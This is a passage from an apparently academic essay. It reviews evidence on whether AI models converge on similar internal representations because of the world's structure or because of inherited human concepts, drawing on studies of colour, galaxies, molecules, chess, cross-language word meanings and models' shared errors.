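The evidence on borders is less clear. *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models* (Faisal and Anastasopoulos, 2022) found that associations between countries matched physical geography surprisingly well, but that models exaggerated geopolitical favouritism when generating text. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped countries by how models responded to them, and found that African countries formed one cluster and wealthy European countries formed another, very tight one. Neighbouring countries often have similar incomes, so these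 clusters could reflect either distance or wealth. A cleaner test would compare pairs of towns the same distance apart, some separated by a border and some not. Population is also hard to separate from fame, since people write more about large cities.

Models can share these weaknesses too. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024) measured how well two families of models predicted social media posts from 927 local populations. The families had different training data, but they did well and badly on largely the same populations. The study does not identify the cause. Some populations' posts may be harder to predict, but if the cause is uneven data, the agreement between models reflects a common human bias.

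### Perception as a source of information about the world

The models match different kinds of structure in different domains.

| Domain | Physical structure | Human structure | What the models match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | Line of wavelengths | Circle closed by purples | The circle, often loosely |
| Pitch | Line of frequencies | Spiral that repeats at the octave | The spiral, in similarity ratings |
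| Places | Positions on the globe | More writing about famous places | The globe, with larger errors for neglected places |
| Night sky | Positions in three dimensions | Directions seen from Earth | The directions, when prompted for them |

This pattern resembles John Locke's seventeenth-century distinction between primary and secondary qualities. Primary qualities, such as shape, number and position, belong to objects whether or not anyone perceives them. Secondary qualities, such as colour, sound, taste and warmth, are powers to produce sensations in us. In Locke's example, the same water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and warm to one that has been cooled, but an object never feels like a globe to one hand and a square to the other.

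Even so, secondary qualities contain information about the world. Heat flows from the warmed hand into the water and from the water into the cooled hand, so each hand correctly detects whether the water is warmer or colder than itself. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Kumar and colleagues, who found that people tend to describe the smells of chemically similar molecules in similar terms. A classifier given only chemical features could predict the descriptions with a score of 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

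Colour vision discards most of the information in the spectrum, but many of the differences people see are real. If two tomatoes look different side by side in the same light, they almost certainly reflect light differently, and one may be riper. A text model that learns to separate red tomatoes from green ones has inherited an accurate human observation. If it also places violet near red, it has learned something about human vision, because pure violet and pure red light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum.

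## Tests on data and systems less shaped by human concepts

The tests on colour, sound and place mostly used models trained on human writing or photographs. A more direct test removes as much human influence as possible from the data and systems, then checks whether separate systems still represent things alike. They should still agree if the agreement comes from the structure of the world, but less so if they inherited it from people.

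Neither result would be conclusive. Agreement can fall because the new data are poorer, as probably happened with the transcripts of speech to one child, and it can persist because the systems have similar designs. Each test also removes only part of the human influence, because no dataset is entirely free of it.

### Models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models on molecules, materials and proteins. Many are interatomic potentials, which predict a structure's energy and the forces on each atom from the elements and positions of its atoms. Others learned from protein sequences or shapes, or from SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings, such as CCO for ethanol. Another three are general language models.

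The group took 50,000 structures from each of four collections of molecules and materials, plus a set of proteins, and recorded the vectors in each model's last hidden layer. Their main measure was a form of centred kernel alignment (CKA) that counts only pairs that are close neighbours in both models. A second measure, which covers the whole space, gave similar results.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* reports that models given strings agree with models given atomic positions about the small molecules in QM9, a standard dataset. This agreement exceeds the highest values found between language and vision models, although an earlier version of the paper's abstract, covering 49 models, calls the agreement across input types "modest". The two inputs also match much more closely than a picture and a caption. A SMILES string gives a molecule's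 atoms and bonds, and the QM9 molecules are close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the string largely determines the positions. This is close to the one-to-one relationship that Huh and colleagues assume in their derivation.

Models of protein sequences and structures aligned nearly twice as well as the best cases for small molecules. But some of these models, such as ESM3 and ProstT5, learned from both sequences and structures. They may agree partly because their training connected the two, as CLIP's training connected pictures with captions.

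Among the materials models, those that predicted energies more accurately aligned more closely with the best one, UMA Medium. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts this trend, but some of the resemblance may come from shared data, because UMA Medium's training data included OMat24, which supplied the test structures and trained many of the other models. On small molecules, however, MACE-OFF predicted energies well but aligned weakly with the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. MACE-OFF was also trained on different molecules, with energies calculated by a different method, which could also explain the weak alignment.

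On familiar structures, models that shared only a training set generally agreed more than models that shared only an architecture. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) likewise reports that potentials organise chemical space in distinct ways, and that a model's original training still strongly affected its features after further training on new data. If the physical world alone determined how models organise chemical space, the choice of training set should matter less, at least once the sets were large and varied enough.

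#### Agreement through missing information

Agreement looked very different on unfamiliar structures. To study it, the group used a measure called information imbalance. For each structure, they found its nearest neighbour in model A and looked up that neighbour's rank in model B, where rank 1 is the closest. The score is:

imbalance from A to B = 2 × average rank / number of structures

The score is close to 0 if A's nearest neighbours are also B's, and about 1 if A's don't help predict B's. The group calculated it in both directions because one model can contain all the information in another and more.

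On the familiar materials in OMat24, strong models agreed closely, while weak models had high imbalance in both directions, so each had learned something different. OMol25 contains large, complex molecules that most of the potentials were not trained on. Almost all the models did badly on these molecules but had low imbalance in both directions, because they had kept nearly the same information and lost the rest. They also now clustered by architecture instead of by training set.

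Models can agree closely because they share a limitation. If several models could distinguish unfamiliar molecules only by size, they would agree almost perfectly about a real property but capture very little chemistry. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models do not yet encode a universal structure of matter.

### Galaxies

In *The Platonic Universe* (2025), Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues compared models on different observations of the same galaxies. The reference images came from Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), a camera on a ground-based telescope that records mainly visible light. They matched these with infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), images from another ground-based survey, and spectra, which measure a galaxy's light at each wavelength, from an instrument called DESI. They used the mutual nearest-neighbour score with ten neighbours and corrected it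 for chance.

| Compared with HSC images | Galaxies | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JWST infrared images | 1,670 | 0.6% | 7.0–15.9% |
| Legacy Survey images | 102,000 | 0.01% | 0.6–3.8% |
| DESI spectra | 18,600 | 0.05% | 0.5–1.4% |

The Legacy Survey images resemble the HSC images more than the JWST images do, but their scores are lower, probably because ten neighbours among 102,000 galaxies is a much stricter test than ten among 1,670.

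Most of the models had trained on ordinary photographs, some with captions, and on few or no galaxy images. Their agreement shows that features learned from everyday pictures also sort galaxies fairly consistently, but human choices still shaped their training data. The comparison between AstroPTv2 and Specformer is more informative because neither model trained on captions, articles or everyday photographs. AstroPTv2 learned only from galaxy images and Specformer only from spectra. The largest AstroPTv2 model scored 1.4% with Specformer, the highest result in the spectra comparison and about 26 times chance.

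This is the closest equivalent so far to Brown's powdered minerals. The agreement is very small, about one shared neighbour for every seven galaxies. A galaxy's colour in an image is a rough summary of its spectrum, so even an untrained network might produce some of the agreement.

Borrell and colleagues also tested whether the agreement involves physics. They fitted linear probes for three properties: stellar mass, the rate of star formation relative to that mass, and redshift, which measures how much a galaxy's light has been stretched and indicates its distance. When the probes recovered these properties more accurately from a model, that model generally had more similar neighbours across instruments. CKA showed no such trend in most tests. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that calibrating the best score from many layers can by itself remove a trend in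 CKA. That cannot explain the CKA result for galaxies, because Borrell and colleagues used one chosen layer per model.

In an experiment on 21 pairs of models, the group removed the directions that the probes used. The neighbour score fell by 7% on average, whereas removing the same number of random directions raised it by 7%. The three physical properties tested therefore contribute to the agreement between models, but most of it remains without them.

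*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with 36 models. All 139 comparisons showed significant neighbour agreement at some layer, even after a correction for picking the best layer. Larger models did not agree more, which conflicts with the modest trend that Borrell and colleagues found outside one model family.

The group then fitted probes for redshift on one survey and applied them to another. Within a survey, the probes explained about half of the variation in redshift (an R² of 0.503). Every transfer between HSC and COSMOS-Web, a JWST survey, failed. The median R² was −1.43, much worse than guessing the average redshift for every galaxy.

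The models may still share structure. As with the two arrangements of "cat", "kitten" and "truck", rotating a space keeps every point's neighbours the same, but a probe that depends on one direction stops working. But the result shows that researchers cannot infer from matching neighbours that two sets of vectors encode a physical quantity in the same way. Statistically removing brightness, colour and redshift left most of the neighbour agreement intact. The remaining agreement might come from a galaxy's shape, but for pairs of images it might also come from the galaxy's tilt as seen from Earth or from other objects in the frame.

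### Other animals

Macaques have no written language, so human words cannot have taught them which objects are alike. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Cichy and colleagues that compared human and macaque responses to the same 92 pictures of objects. In people, the researchers recorded the brain's magnetic fields and measured how easily a classifier could distinguish the signals for each pair of pictures. In macaques, they used recordings from single neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and treated two pictures as similar if they produced correlated responses.

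The researchers then compared the two tables using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which is also used to compare AI models. The human signals matched the macaque recordings between about 66 and 141 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Both species therefore treat some of the same objects as alike within a fraction of a second.

Conwell and colleagues, in *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025), used vectors from image models and from language models to predict how the visual cortex of people and macaques responded to 1,000 captioned photographs. The pattern of results was very similar in both species. Macaques have no language, so language models cannot be predicting their responses because language has shaped their vision, as some researchers had suggested for humans. A better explanation is that captions preserve some of the visual structure that a primate can detect without language.

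These comparisons remove the influence of language and most of human culture, but people and macaques inherited similar eyes and brains from a common ancestor. Macaques, like most people, have three types of cone, so agreement about colour would not show that the hue circle exists outside primate vision. People also chose all the pictures. Comparisons with animals that have very different eyes, such as bees or octopuses, would be more independent.

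### Simulated worlds

In a simulation, researchers know every fact about the world and control how the data depend on it. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) uses a simulated world that contains only the coordinates of 5,075 cities. Seven geometric tasks turn these coordinates into training data for models that learn to predict sequences. People chose the cities and the tasks, but nobody decided which facts about a city were worth recording.

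Models trained on different tasks arranged the same cities in clearly different ways. So models of the same world don't necessarily represent it alike, even when the data hasn't been filtered through human concepts. For example, a model that needed only distances from a central point could place two cities on opposite sides of that point close together, but a model that needed directions would have to separate them.

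Training on several tasks at once made the models' representations more alike, even when two models had no task in common. This supports the multitask scaling hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. It also shows that a common world can lead models to similar representations without human descriptions or a shared task, though these models were trained with the same general method.

More tasks did not always help, because some, which Park calls divergent, made it harder for a model to fit new cities into its existing arrangement during later training. If real training data also contain such tasks, a model could have an orderly arrangement of familiar things and still place new ones badly.

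### Orbits without a law of gravity

Accurate prediction does not guarantee that a model has learned the causes behind its data. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the paths of planets, and it predicted them very accurately. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, on which the acceleration of a planet towards its star depends on the star's mass *M* and the distance *r*:

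a = GM / r²

where *G* is a constant. Their method, an inductive bias probe, gives a trained model a small amount of data from a new task and examines how it extrapolates. If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should extrapolate in line with Newton's forces. When the group searched for a formula that described the model's force predictions, they found a physically nonsensical law.

The model could predict well without the law because planets follow regular curves. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A short calculation shows why a predictor may not need forces. If x₀ and x₁ are a planet's last two positions, separated by a short time Δt, the next position is approximately:

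x₂ ≈ 2x₁ − x₀ + a(Δt)²

A model that received only these two positions would have to compute the acceleration, *a*, and therefore something equivalent to gravity, but it can just continue the curve if it receives a long history.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that even a model the size of GPT-2, an early large language model, did not learn to represent forces when trained on 20 billion tokens (small units of data). It argues that which of these descriptions a model learns depends on its inductive biases, the preferences built into its design and training.

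Two such models might agree closely because both represent the size and shape of each orbit, although neither represents the force. Such agreement would not support the inherited-bias explanation, because planets do follow nearly elliptical paths. It would fit the modest reading of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on the statistics of their data. But it would count against assuming that a model that predicts accurately has recovered the process that generates the data.

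### Chess without human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules but no human games, opening books or advice. If people's chess concepts were only habits passed from player to player, we would have no particular reason to expect AlphaZero to develop them.

McGrath and colleagues, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), fitted linear probes to the network at different stages of training to look for concepts that human players and conventional chess programs use, such as the balance of pieces and king safety. Many of these concepts became easier to recover as AlphaZero improved. The researchers also used the number of each type of piece to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. The resulting weights were close to the standard values in chess books, where a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five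 and a queen nine.

People invented the rules of chess, and a rook's value follows from those rules rather than from human choice. Human players and AlphaZero, which learned without human examples, appear to have discovered that value separately. This is some of the clearest evidence that a human concept can reflect the structure of a task closely enough for a system to arrive at it independently.

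However, a probe can find only the concepts researchers look for. Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), therefore searched AlphaZero for concepts that do not appear in human games. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts and then did better on new positions of the same kind. AlphaZero's concepts thus overlap with human ones but are not identical to them. Chess has fixed rules and one clear goal, so a system that learned about kitchens or forests could vary much more in what it represents.

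### What instruments can carry

Defenders of the inherited-bias explanation can object that telescopes, chemical databases and simulations are human products too. Duraphe and colleagues describe how light from a galaxy becomes a training example. The light passes through space and often the atmosphere, the telescope and detector distort it, software calibrates the signal, and a catalogue may add estimates that depend on further theory. Astronomers chose or designed the telescope, detector, software and catalogue.

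However, an instrument built by people does not necessarily transmit their concepts. It can pass on a category only if something in the data varies with that category. The images in the galaxy tests could pass on the idea of a galaxy as a single object, because each one is centred on a catalogue entry. Borrell and colleagues also converted the telescope data into three colour channels to suit models built for photographs. But neither the centring nor the conversion marks one galaxy as spiral and another as elliptical, so a model that separates the two types without labels must be using differences in their light.

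Selection is more of a problem because, as in the example of fruit and tools, it can create a relation that does not exist in the world. If a telescope detects every nearby galaxy but only the bright distant ones, every distant galaxy in its catalogue will be bright. Borrell and colleagues identify a similar effect in their data, where more distant galaxies tend to have more mass. Two models trained on such catalogues could agree about a connection that is much weaker in the universe than in the data. This connection would be just as misleading as one that came from human concepts, even though it came from the limits of telescopes.

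The atomic positions in a crystal contain no information about whether people use it as a gemstone or a pigment, but a model's training data can still reflect human theory. Nearly all the interatomic potentials that Edamadaka and colleagues tested were trained on energies calculated with PBE, a family of approximations to quantum mechanics. If the approximation is wrong for some material, many models will share the error.

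The models trained on SMILES strings received no calculated energies, so they cannot have inherited errors from PBE, but they did inherit the chemist's concept of a bond because the notation depends on it. The potentials receive elements and positions, with no list of bonds. If both kinds of model place the same molecules close together, neither PBE's errors nor the notation can easily explain the similarity alone. Both could still group molecules by something simpler, such as which elements they contain, so a stricter test would compare molecules with the same chemical formula.

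Medical images allow a more direct test of the influence of human labels. *Self-supervision drives representational convergence in medical foundation models more than clinical supervision* (2026) compared 18 image models and 7 text models, using data that included 650,982 chest X-rays. It reports that training on the images' own structure did more to make the models alike than training with clinical information did. If doctors' categories were the main source of agreement, we would expect the opposite. But human choices still affect the images, because clinicians decide whom to X-ray and how to position them.

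### Learners from another planet

In a thought experiment that removes all human influence, beings on another planet build neural networks and train them on their own records. They have never had contact with people, so if their networks represented things as ours do, human habits could not be the reason.

The comparison would need items that both sets of learners could observe, such as distant galaxies, chemical elements and crystals. Agreement about these would be very strong evidence for the world-structure explanation. Agreement about colour would be more surprising, because the other learners might have two or seven types of colour receptor, or might sense only heat.

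Disagreement would be harder to interpret. If we gave their networks photographs of oranges, lemons and trucks, the networks might arrange them in ways that made no sense to us. That would not show that people had invented the similarity between oranges and lemons, because the networks would not have been trained on plants from Earth. Like the interatomic potentials on unfamiliar molecules, they might retain only the crudest features.

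The thought experiment therefore separates human influence from Earth's influence, which Ramidi and Scharp also list as a possible source of shared structure. Two models could agree about an uninhabited forest because both had learned something that is true on Earth but nowhere else.

The other learners' purposes would also matter. Networks from two planets might represent crystals differently, as Park's models did with cities, if one learned only about their hardness and the other only about how they conduct electricity. We could infer little about the world from such a difference unless both networks had trained on a wide range of problems.

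Researchers can already run a small version of this experiment by creating two simulated worlds with different physical laws and training several models in each, using the same tasks and methods. If models within each world arranged their representations alike, but the arrangement differed between worlds in the way the laws predict, the difference would have to come from the worlds themselves.

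## Tests that change the human categories while the world stays the same

A test can also keep the world the same and change the people who describe it, which reverses the experiment with two simulated worlds. Models that learn from people with different categories should arrange the same things differently if they inherit their arrangement from human categories, and in much the same way if the arrangement comes from the world.

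Languages and cultures provide a natural version of this experiment, which Ramidi and Scharp propose as a direction for research. But people everywhere have similar eyes, bodies and brains, and an English model and a Japanese model could agree for that reason. Comparing languages can reveal categories that differ between groups but not biases that everyone shares, so disagreement between such models is more informative than agreement.

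### Word meanings in 41 languages

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 everyday meanings across 41 languages from ten families. Each language had its own word vectors, trained separately on that language's Wikipedia, so the study in effect compared separately trained models, though very simple ones. To score the meaning "beautiful" in English and French, the group took four steps:

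1. Find the 100 words closest to "beautiful" in English.
2. Translate them into French and look up how similar each translation is to "beau".
3. Correlate the two lists of similarities.
4. Do the same starting from French, and average the two results.

The closest English words to "beautiful" were "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities between 0.51 and 0.55. The French translations of these words had similarities of 0.20 to 0.32 with "beau", which lowered the score. Even two sets of English vectors from different collections of text averaged only 0.53, so a score of 1 is not a realistic target.

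| Meaning | Average alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| Numbers, times and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

Natural things, such as feathers and branches, had some of the lowest alignment scores, although a simple version of the world-structure explanation predicts that they would align best because they exist whether or not anyone names them. Concrete words also did not align significantly better than abstract ones. Thompson and colleagues suggest that numbers, times and kinship terms align well because each forms a tight system. For example, "son", "daughter", "mother" and "father" differ mainly in gender and generation. Counting in tens is a cultural invention, but any language that adopts it has to relate "five" to "ten" in the same way.

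However, these domains are only partly cultural. Seven is one more than six everywhere, and every child has biological parents. The ranking therefore counts against the idea that models agree most about physical objects, but it does not show that agreement comes only from convention.

The link with culture is stronger evidence for inheritance, because random errors in the vectors would not follow cultural similarity. The group compared societies on 92 cultural traits that do not involve language, such as how people obtain food and whom they marry. Societies that shared more traits had more similar word meanings, even after the group accounted for geography and the history of the languages. Culture, history and geography together explained about 36% of the variation in alignment.

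*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, by Lewis et al. (2023), found a similar link with geographical, environmental and cultural distance in 35 languages. Lewis et al. also trained models on English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. Because all the essays were in English, differences between these models are harder to attribute to vocabulary or grammar. But unlike Thompson and colleagues, they found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones, so the evidence on physical objects is mixed.

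#### Climate as a confounder

The world also changes somewhat when the language changes. Thompson and colleagues found the strongest links with culture for words about food and drink, time, animals and the body. People in a herding society and a fishing society may write differently about animals because they have different customs, or because they live among different animals.

Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, examined this problem with word vectors from 53 languages. They described each word by its values on 13 dimensions that brain research has linked to meaning, including colour, taste, movement, emotion and number. To find a word's value for colour, they averaged its distances from colour words such as "red" and "blue". The correlation between two languages averaged about 0.56 when they used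 these values and about 0.40 when they used each word's distances from the whole vocabulary. Random groups of words also did worse than the 13 dimensions, so having fewer numbers does not fully explain the gain.

Differences between languages along these dimensions were related to climate, even after accounting for geographic, linguistic and cultural distance. Ratings by 253 speakers of eight languages supported this result. Climate affects what people see, eat and wear, so some variation that looks cultural may come from different surroundings. However, the dimensions that languages share most closely are ones the human brain appears to use. This is consistent with the models having inherited them from human biology, which no comparison between languages can rule out.

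### Language models trained on one language each

Word vectors are crude models. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with Goldfish language models, each trained on a single language. An audit found that the non-English training data contained at most 0.1% English text, so those models had almost no chance to learn from direct translations into English.

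The group gave the models translated sentences and compared their vectors using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Across 36 pairs of languages, the average was 0.78 with the correct translations and 0.17 with shuffled ones. Five larger models from different research groups averaged 0.71, against 0.18 after shuffling. With a single rotation from one model's space to another's, the group found the right translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it.

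Another experiment tested whether one model could use another's vectors. The researchers gave the English model a sentence about the capital of one country and took its vector for the country's name. They rotated this vector and inserted it into the German model as that model processed a sentence about a different country. This made the first country's capital a more likely answer in 85% of cases. The figure was 98% for vectors from the German model and about 50% for random vectors. The English vectors also worked better than random ones in four other languages.

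The German model used a state from the English one in roughly the right way, which is the kind of evidence about use that Landau and Keren ask for. Evidently, a model does not need the particular categories of its training language to represent countries and capitals in a way that other models can use.

The models' disagreements are harder to interpret. English and German scored 0.82, but Chinese and Arabic only 0.64. The best predictor of a pair's score was the difference in grammar between the two languages, with a correlation of −0.64. This suggests that much of the variation comes from how languages build sentences rather than how their speakers classify things. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes how this could happen, using artificial languages that share high-level rules for generating sentences but differ in low-level ones. Models of these languages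 also become more alike as the languages do, although the theory includes no differences in culture.

The test sentences also make agreement more likely because they are translations. A translator preserves the original writer's decisions about what to mention and how to group it. Cultural differences would be more likely to appear in passages on the same subject by writers who had not seen each other's work.

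Zhou and colleagues may also have found agreement because they compared only models that predict each word from the words before it. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found higher CKA among three models of this type than between any of them and a fourth with a different design. Design predicted agreement better than the developer or the source of the data did. But only one model had the other design, and the mutual nearest-neighbour score did not show the same division.

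#### A comparison across 81 languages

Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, covered many more languages but used models trained on all of them together. They gave two such models, mBERT and XLM-R-large, the words for 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. For each pair of languages, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare how word pairs ranked by similarity within each vocabulary.

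| Group of concepts | Average correlation, mBERT | Average correlation, XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|
| Social and cultural | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Nature and motion | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| All 196 concepts | 0.09 | 0.07 |

As in the earlier study by Thompson and colleagues, nature words aligned less well than many words connected with social life. This is not a contrast between culture and nature, because the group labelled "social and cultural" also contains numbers, colours, times and properties such as "long" and "sharp", while kinship is in a separate biological group.

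The correlations are also surprisingly low for models that learned all the languages in the same network. Wang and colleagues gave the models isolated words and used only the last layer, which may have hidden much of the shared structure. Every group's correlation was still higher than those from all 2,000 random rearrangements of its concepts, so the agreement is real but weak.

### Colour, kinship and space

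Some vocabularies come closer to the ideal experiment because they divide up things that are physically the same everywhere. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue. *Russian Blues Reveal Effects of Language on Color Discrimination* (2007), by Jonathan Winawer and colleagues, found that Russian speakers distinguished two blues faster when they fell on different sides of this boundary, while English speakers showed no such advantage.

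Loyola and colleagues compared how multilingual models represent matching colours described in different languages. Agreement between languages ranged from 0.15 to 0.7, well above the models' weak match with CIELAB, and was highest in the early layers. The agreement may come from how people describe colours, since phrases such as "light green" and "dark green" have counterparts in many languages.

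These scores cannot show whether a model inherited the Russian boundary, because one extra division among the blues would barely change an average over all colours, and because the same network processed every language. A better test would be to train one model on Russian and another on English, then compare the distances between pairs of blues in each. If models inherit colour categories, the Russian model should separate light and dark blues more than the English one, relative to other colours.

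Kinship is also a useful case because biological descent works the same way in every society. Some languages use one word for both a father and his brother, while English separates them. Thompson and colleagues found high overall alignment for kinship, with higher alignment between societies that had similar settlement patterns, such as community size and organisation (a correlation of 0.28). Both explanations seem partly right here. Descent limits how the terms can relate to each other, and social life influences how people use them within those limits.

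Spatial words vary more between languages. Korean can use one verb, *kkita*, for a ring that fits tightly on a finger and a book that fits tightly in its case, while English speakers have to choose between "on" and "in". Prepositions were among the least aligned words in the study by Thompson and colleagues, as we would expect if languages divide the same physical arrangements differently. But prepositions also have many non-spatial uses, such as "on Monday" and "in trouble". To isolate the spatial uses, researchers could ask speakers of each language to describe the same photographs, then compare how models represent the descriptions.

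### The same pictures under different labels

Researchers can change the categories without changing anything else. They could train several copies of one image model on the same pictures under two labelling schemes, each with the same number of equally sized categories. One scheme might sort animals by descent and the other by how people use them, as pets, livestock or game. If human labels determine how the models represent the pictures, copies trained under the same scheme should have much more similar representations than copies trained under different schemes.

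Three experiments come close, but none is decisive. In *Insights on Representational Similarity in Neural Networks with Canonical Correlation* (2018), Ari Morcos, Maithra Raghu and Samy Bengio trained copies of a network on CIFAR-10 pictures. Some copies learned the true labels, and the others all learned the same randomly assigned labels. The copies trained on true labels became more alike than those trained on random labels. Shared labels therefore produced less agreement when they did not fit the pictures. However, a network can only memorise random labels, whereas any real human scheme would contain patterns that a network could learn.

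In *Use of Superordinate Labels Yields More Robust and Human-like Visual Representations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Seoyoung Ahn, Gregory Zelinsky and Gary Lupyan trained networks with broad labels such as "mammal" and "vehicle", specific labels such as "dog" and "van", or both in turn. The network that learned broad labels first and specific ones second best predicted human similarity judgments and responses in the visual cortex. Labels can therefore change a model's representations while the pictures stay the same. But the broad and specific labels do not conflict, because every dog is also a mammal.

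In *What Makes ImageNet Good for Transfer Learning?*, Minyoung Huh, Pulkit Agrawal and Alexei Efros (2016) compared training on 1,000 specific ImageNet classes with training on 127 broader ones. A network trained only on the broad classes could still separate many of the specific ones. Its labels did not contain those distinctions, so it must have found them in the pictures. This is evidence against the view that labels alone determine how a network arranges images, although people had selected the pictures to illustrate the specific classes.

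A decisive experiment would need to train two copies of an image model on the same pictures, using labelling schemes that cut across each other, such as descent and use. A third copy, trained without labels, would show how much of the arrangement comes from the pictures alone. The experiment would then compare each copy with the same text model. If all three agreed with it about equally well, labels could not be the main reason for the agreement.

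### Holding human judgments fixed

Researchers can also try to remove human influence statistically. They ask people how similar the items are, turn the answers into a similarity table, and check whether two models still agree after accounting for that table. The usual tool is a partial correlation. For models A and B and human judgments H, it is:

r(A, B | H) = [r(A, B) − r(A, H) × r(B, H)] / √[(1 − r(A, H)²) × (1 − r(B, H)²)]

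Suppose the two models' kernels correlate at 0.5 with each other, and at 0.7 and 0.6 with the human judgments. If the human judgments were the only link between the models, we would expect them to correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The actual correlation is 0.08 higher. Dividing this difference by √(0.51 × 0.64), or 0.571, gives a partial correlation of about 0.14.

Human judgments reflect the world, so holding them fixed also removes part of the world's structure. A test that does this therefore doesn't establish that the models inherited most of their agreement from people.

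Two invented cases show the problem. In the first, people and both models learn separately from the world. Human judgments correlate at 0.8 with a physical measure of the items, and each model correlates at 0.7 with the same measure. In the second, people still learn from the world, but the models learn only from people, and each model correlates at 0.7 with human judgments.

| Correlation between the models | Models learn from the world | Models learn from people |
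|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| With human judgments held fixed | 0.26 | 0 |
| With the physical measure held fixed | 0 | 0.26 |

In the first case, controlling for human judgments nearly halves the agreement between models, even though the models inherited nothing from people. A drop like this is therefore weak evidence of inheritance until researchers also control for a physical measure. If controlling for the physical measure reduces agreement more than controlling for human judgments does, the result favours world structure; if it reduces agreement less, the result favours inheritance.

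This comparison is fair only if the two measures are about equally complete and reliable. Noisy human judgments would leave some inherited agreement, so even the remaining 0.14 in the earlier example might come from people. Good physical measures exist for colours, places and molecules, but it is less clear what to measure for oranges, chairs and dogs, because shape, chemistry and ancestry would each give a different table.

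#### Collecting the judgments

Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Du and colleagues (2025) that provides many suitable judgments. In each trial, a person or model picks the odd one out of three objects. Picking the hammer from an orange, a lemon and a hammer implies that the orange and lemon are the most similar pair. Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects, made by people and two AI models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0.

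The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so 4.7 million choices cover less than 0.5% of them. To fill in the rest, the group fitted a vector of 66 numbers to each object for people and for each model. The method favours vectors whose numbers are mostly zero and never negative, and fits them so that the pair with the largest inner product in each triplet is most likely to stay together. The inner products then give a similarity score for every pair of objects. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, such as whether an object is related to animals.

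The models' vectors aligned strongly with the human ones. But a language model that picks the odd one out may be predicting what a person would choose, so its choices could look more human than its internal representations do. To explain why models' kernels agree, researchers should therefore compute the kernels from the models' activations and use the human choices as the control.

Judgments from several cultures would reduce the problem of over-correction. Suppose a model trained on Korean still matched Korean speakers' judgments after researchers controlled for English speakers' judgments and a physical measure. The remaining match would be hard to attribute to world structure, because the controls would have removed most of the structure that both groups perceive. Fu and colleagues' ratings in eight languages are a step toward such a test.

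### Shared mistakes

Two models that agree that Paris is the capital of France may have learned this from accurate records or copied it from people, and their agreement doesn't show which. Shared mistakes can be more revealing. Scholars of old manuscripts use the same idea. If two copies of a text contain the same strange error, it probably came from one scribe, whereas copies that share the right word could descend from different sources.

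Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but large, accurate models made similar errors even when they had different developers and architectures.

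Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so a fair measure has to allow for accuracy. Goel and colleagues (2025) do this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a score of the form:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every answer. Across 130 language models, the group found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

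These results show that models' errors are far from independent, but they don't show that the errors came from people. Faulty answer keys could explain some of the shared errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer marked as correct. Two strong models may both give the true answer and lose the point. If each has only 40 recorded errors, the faulty questions could account for half of them, but they could account for at most 7% of a weak model's 300 errors. This would make strong models' mistakes look more alike even if their real mistakes were unrelated.

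#### Mistakes from people and mistakes from training

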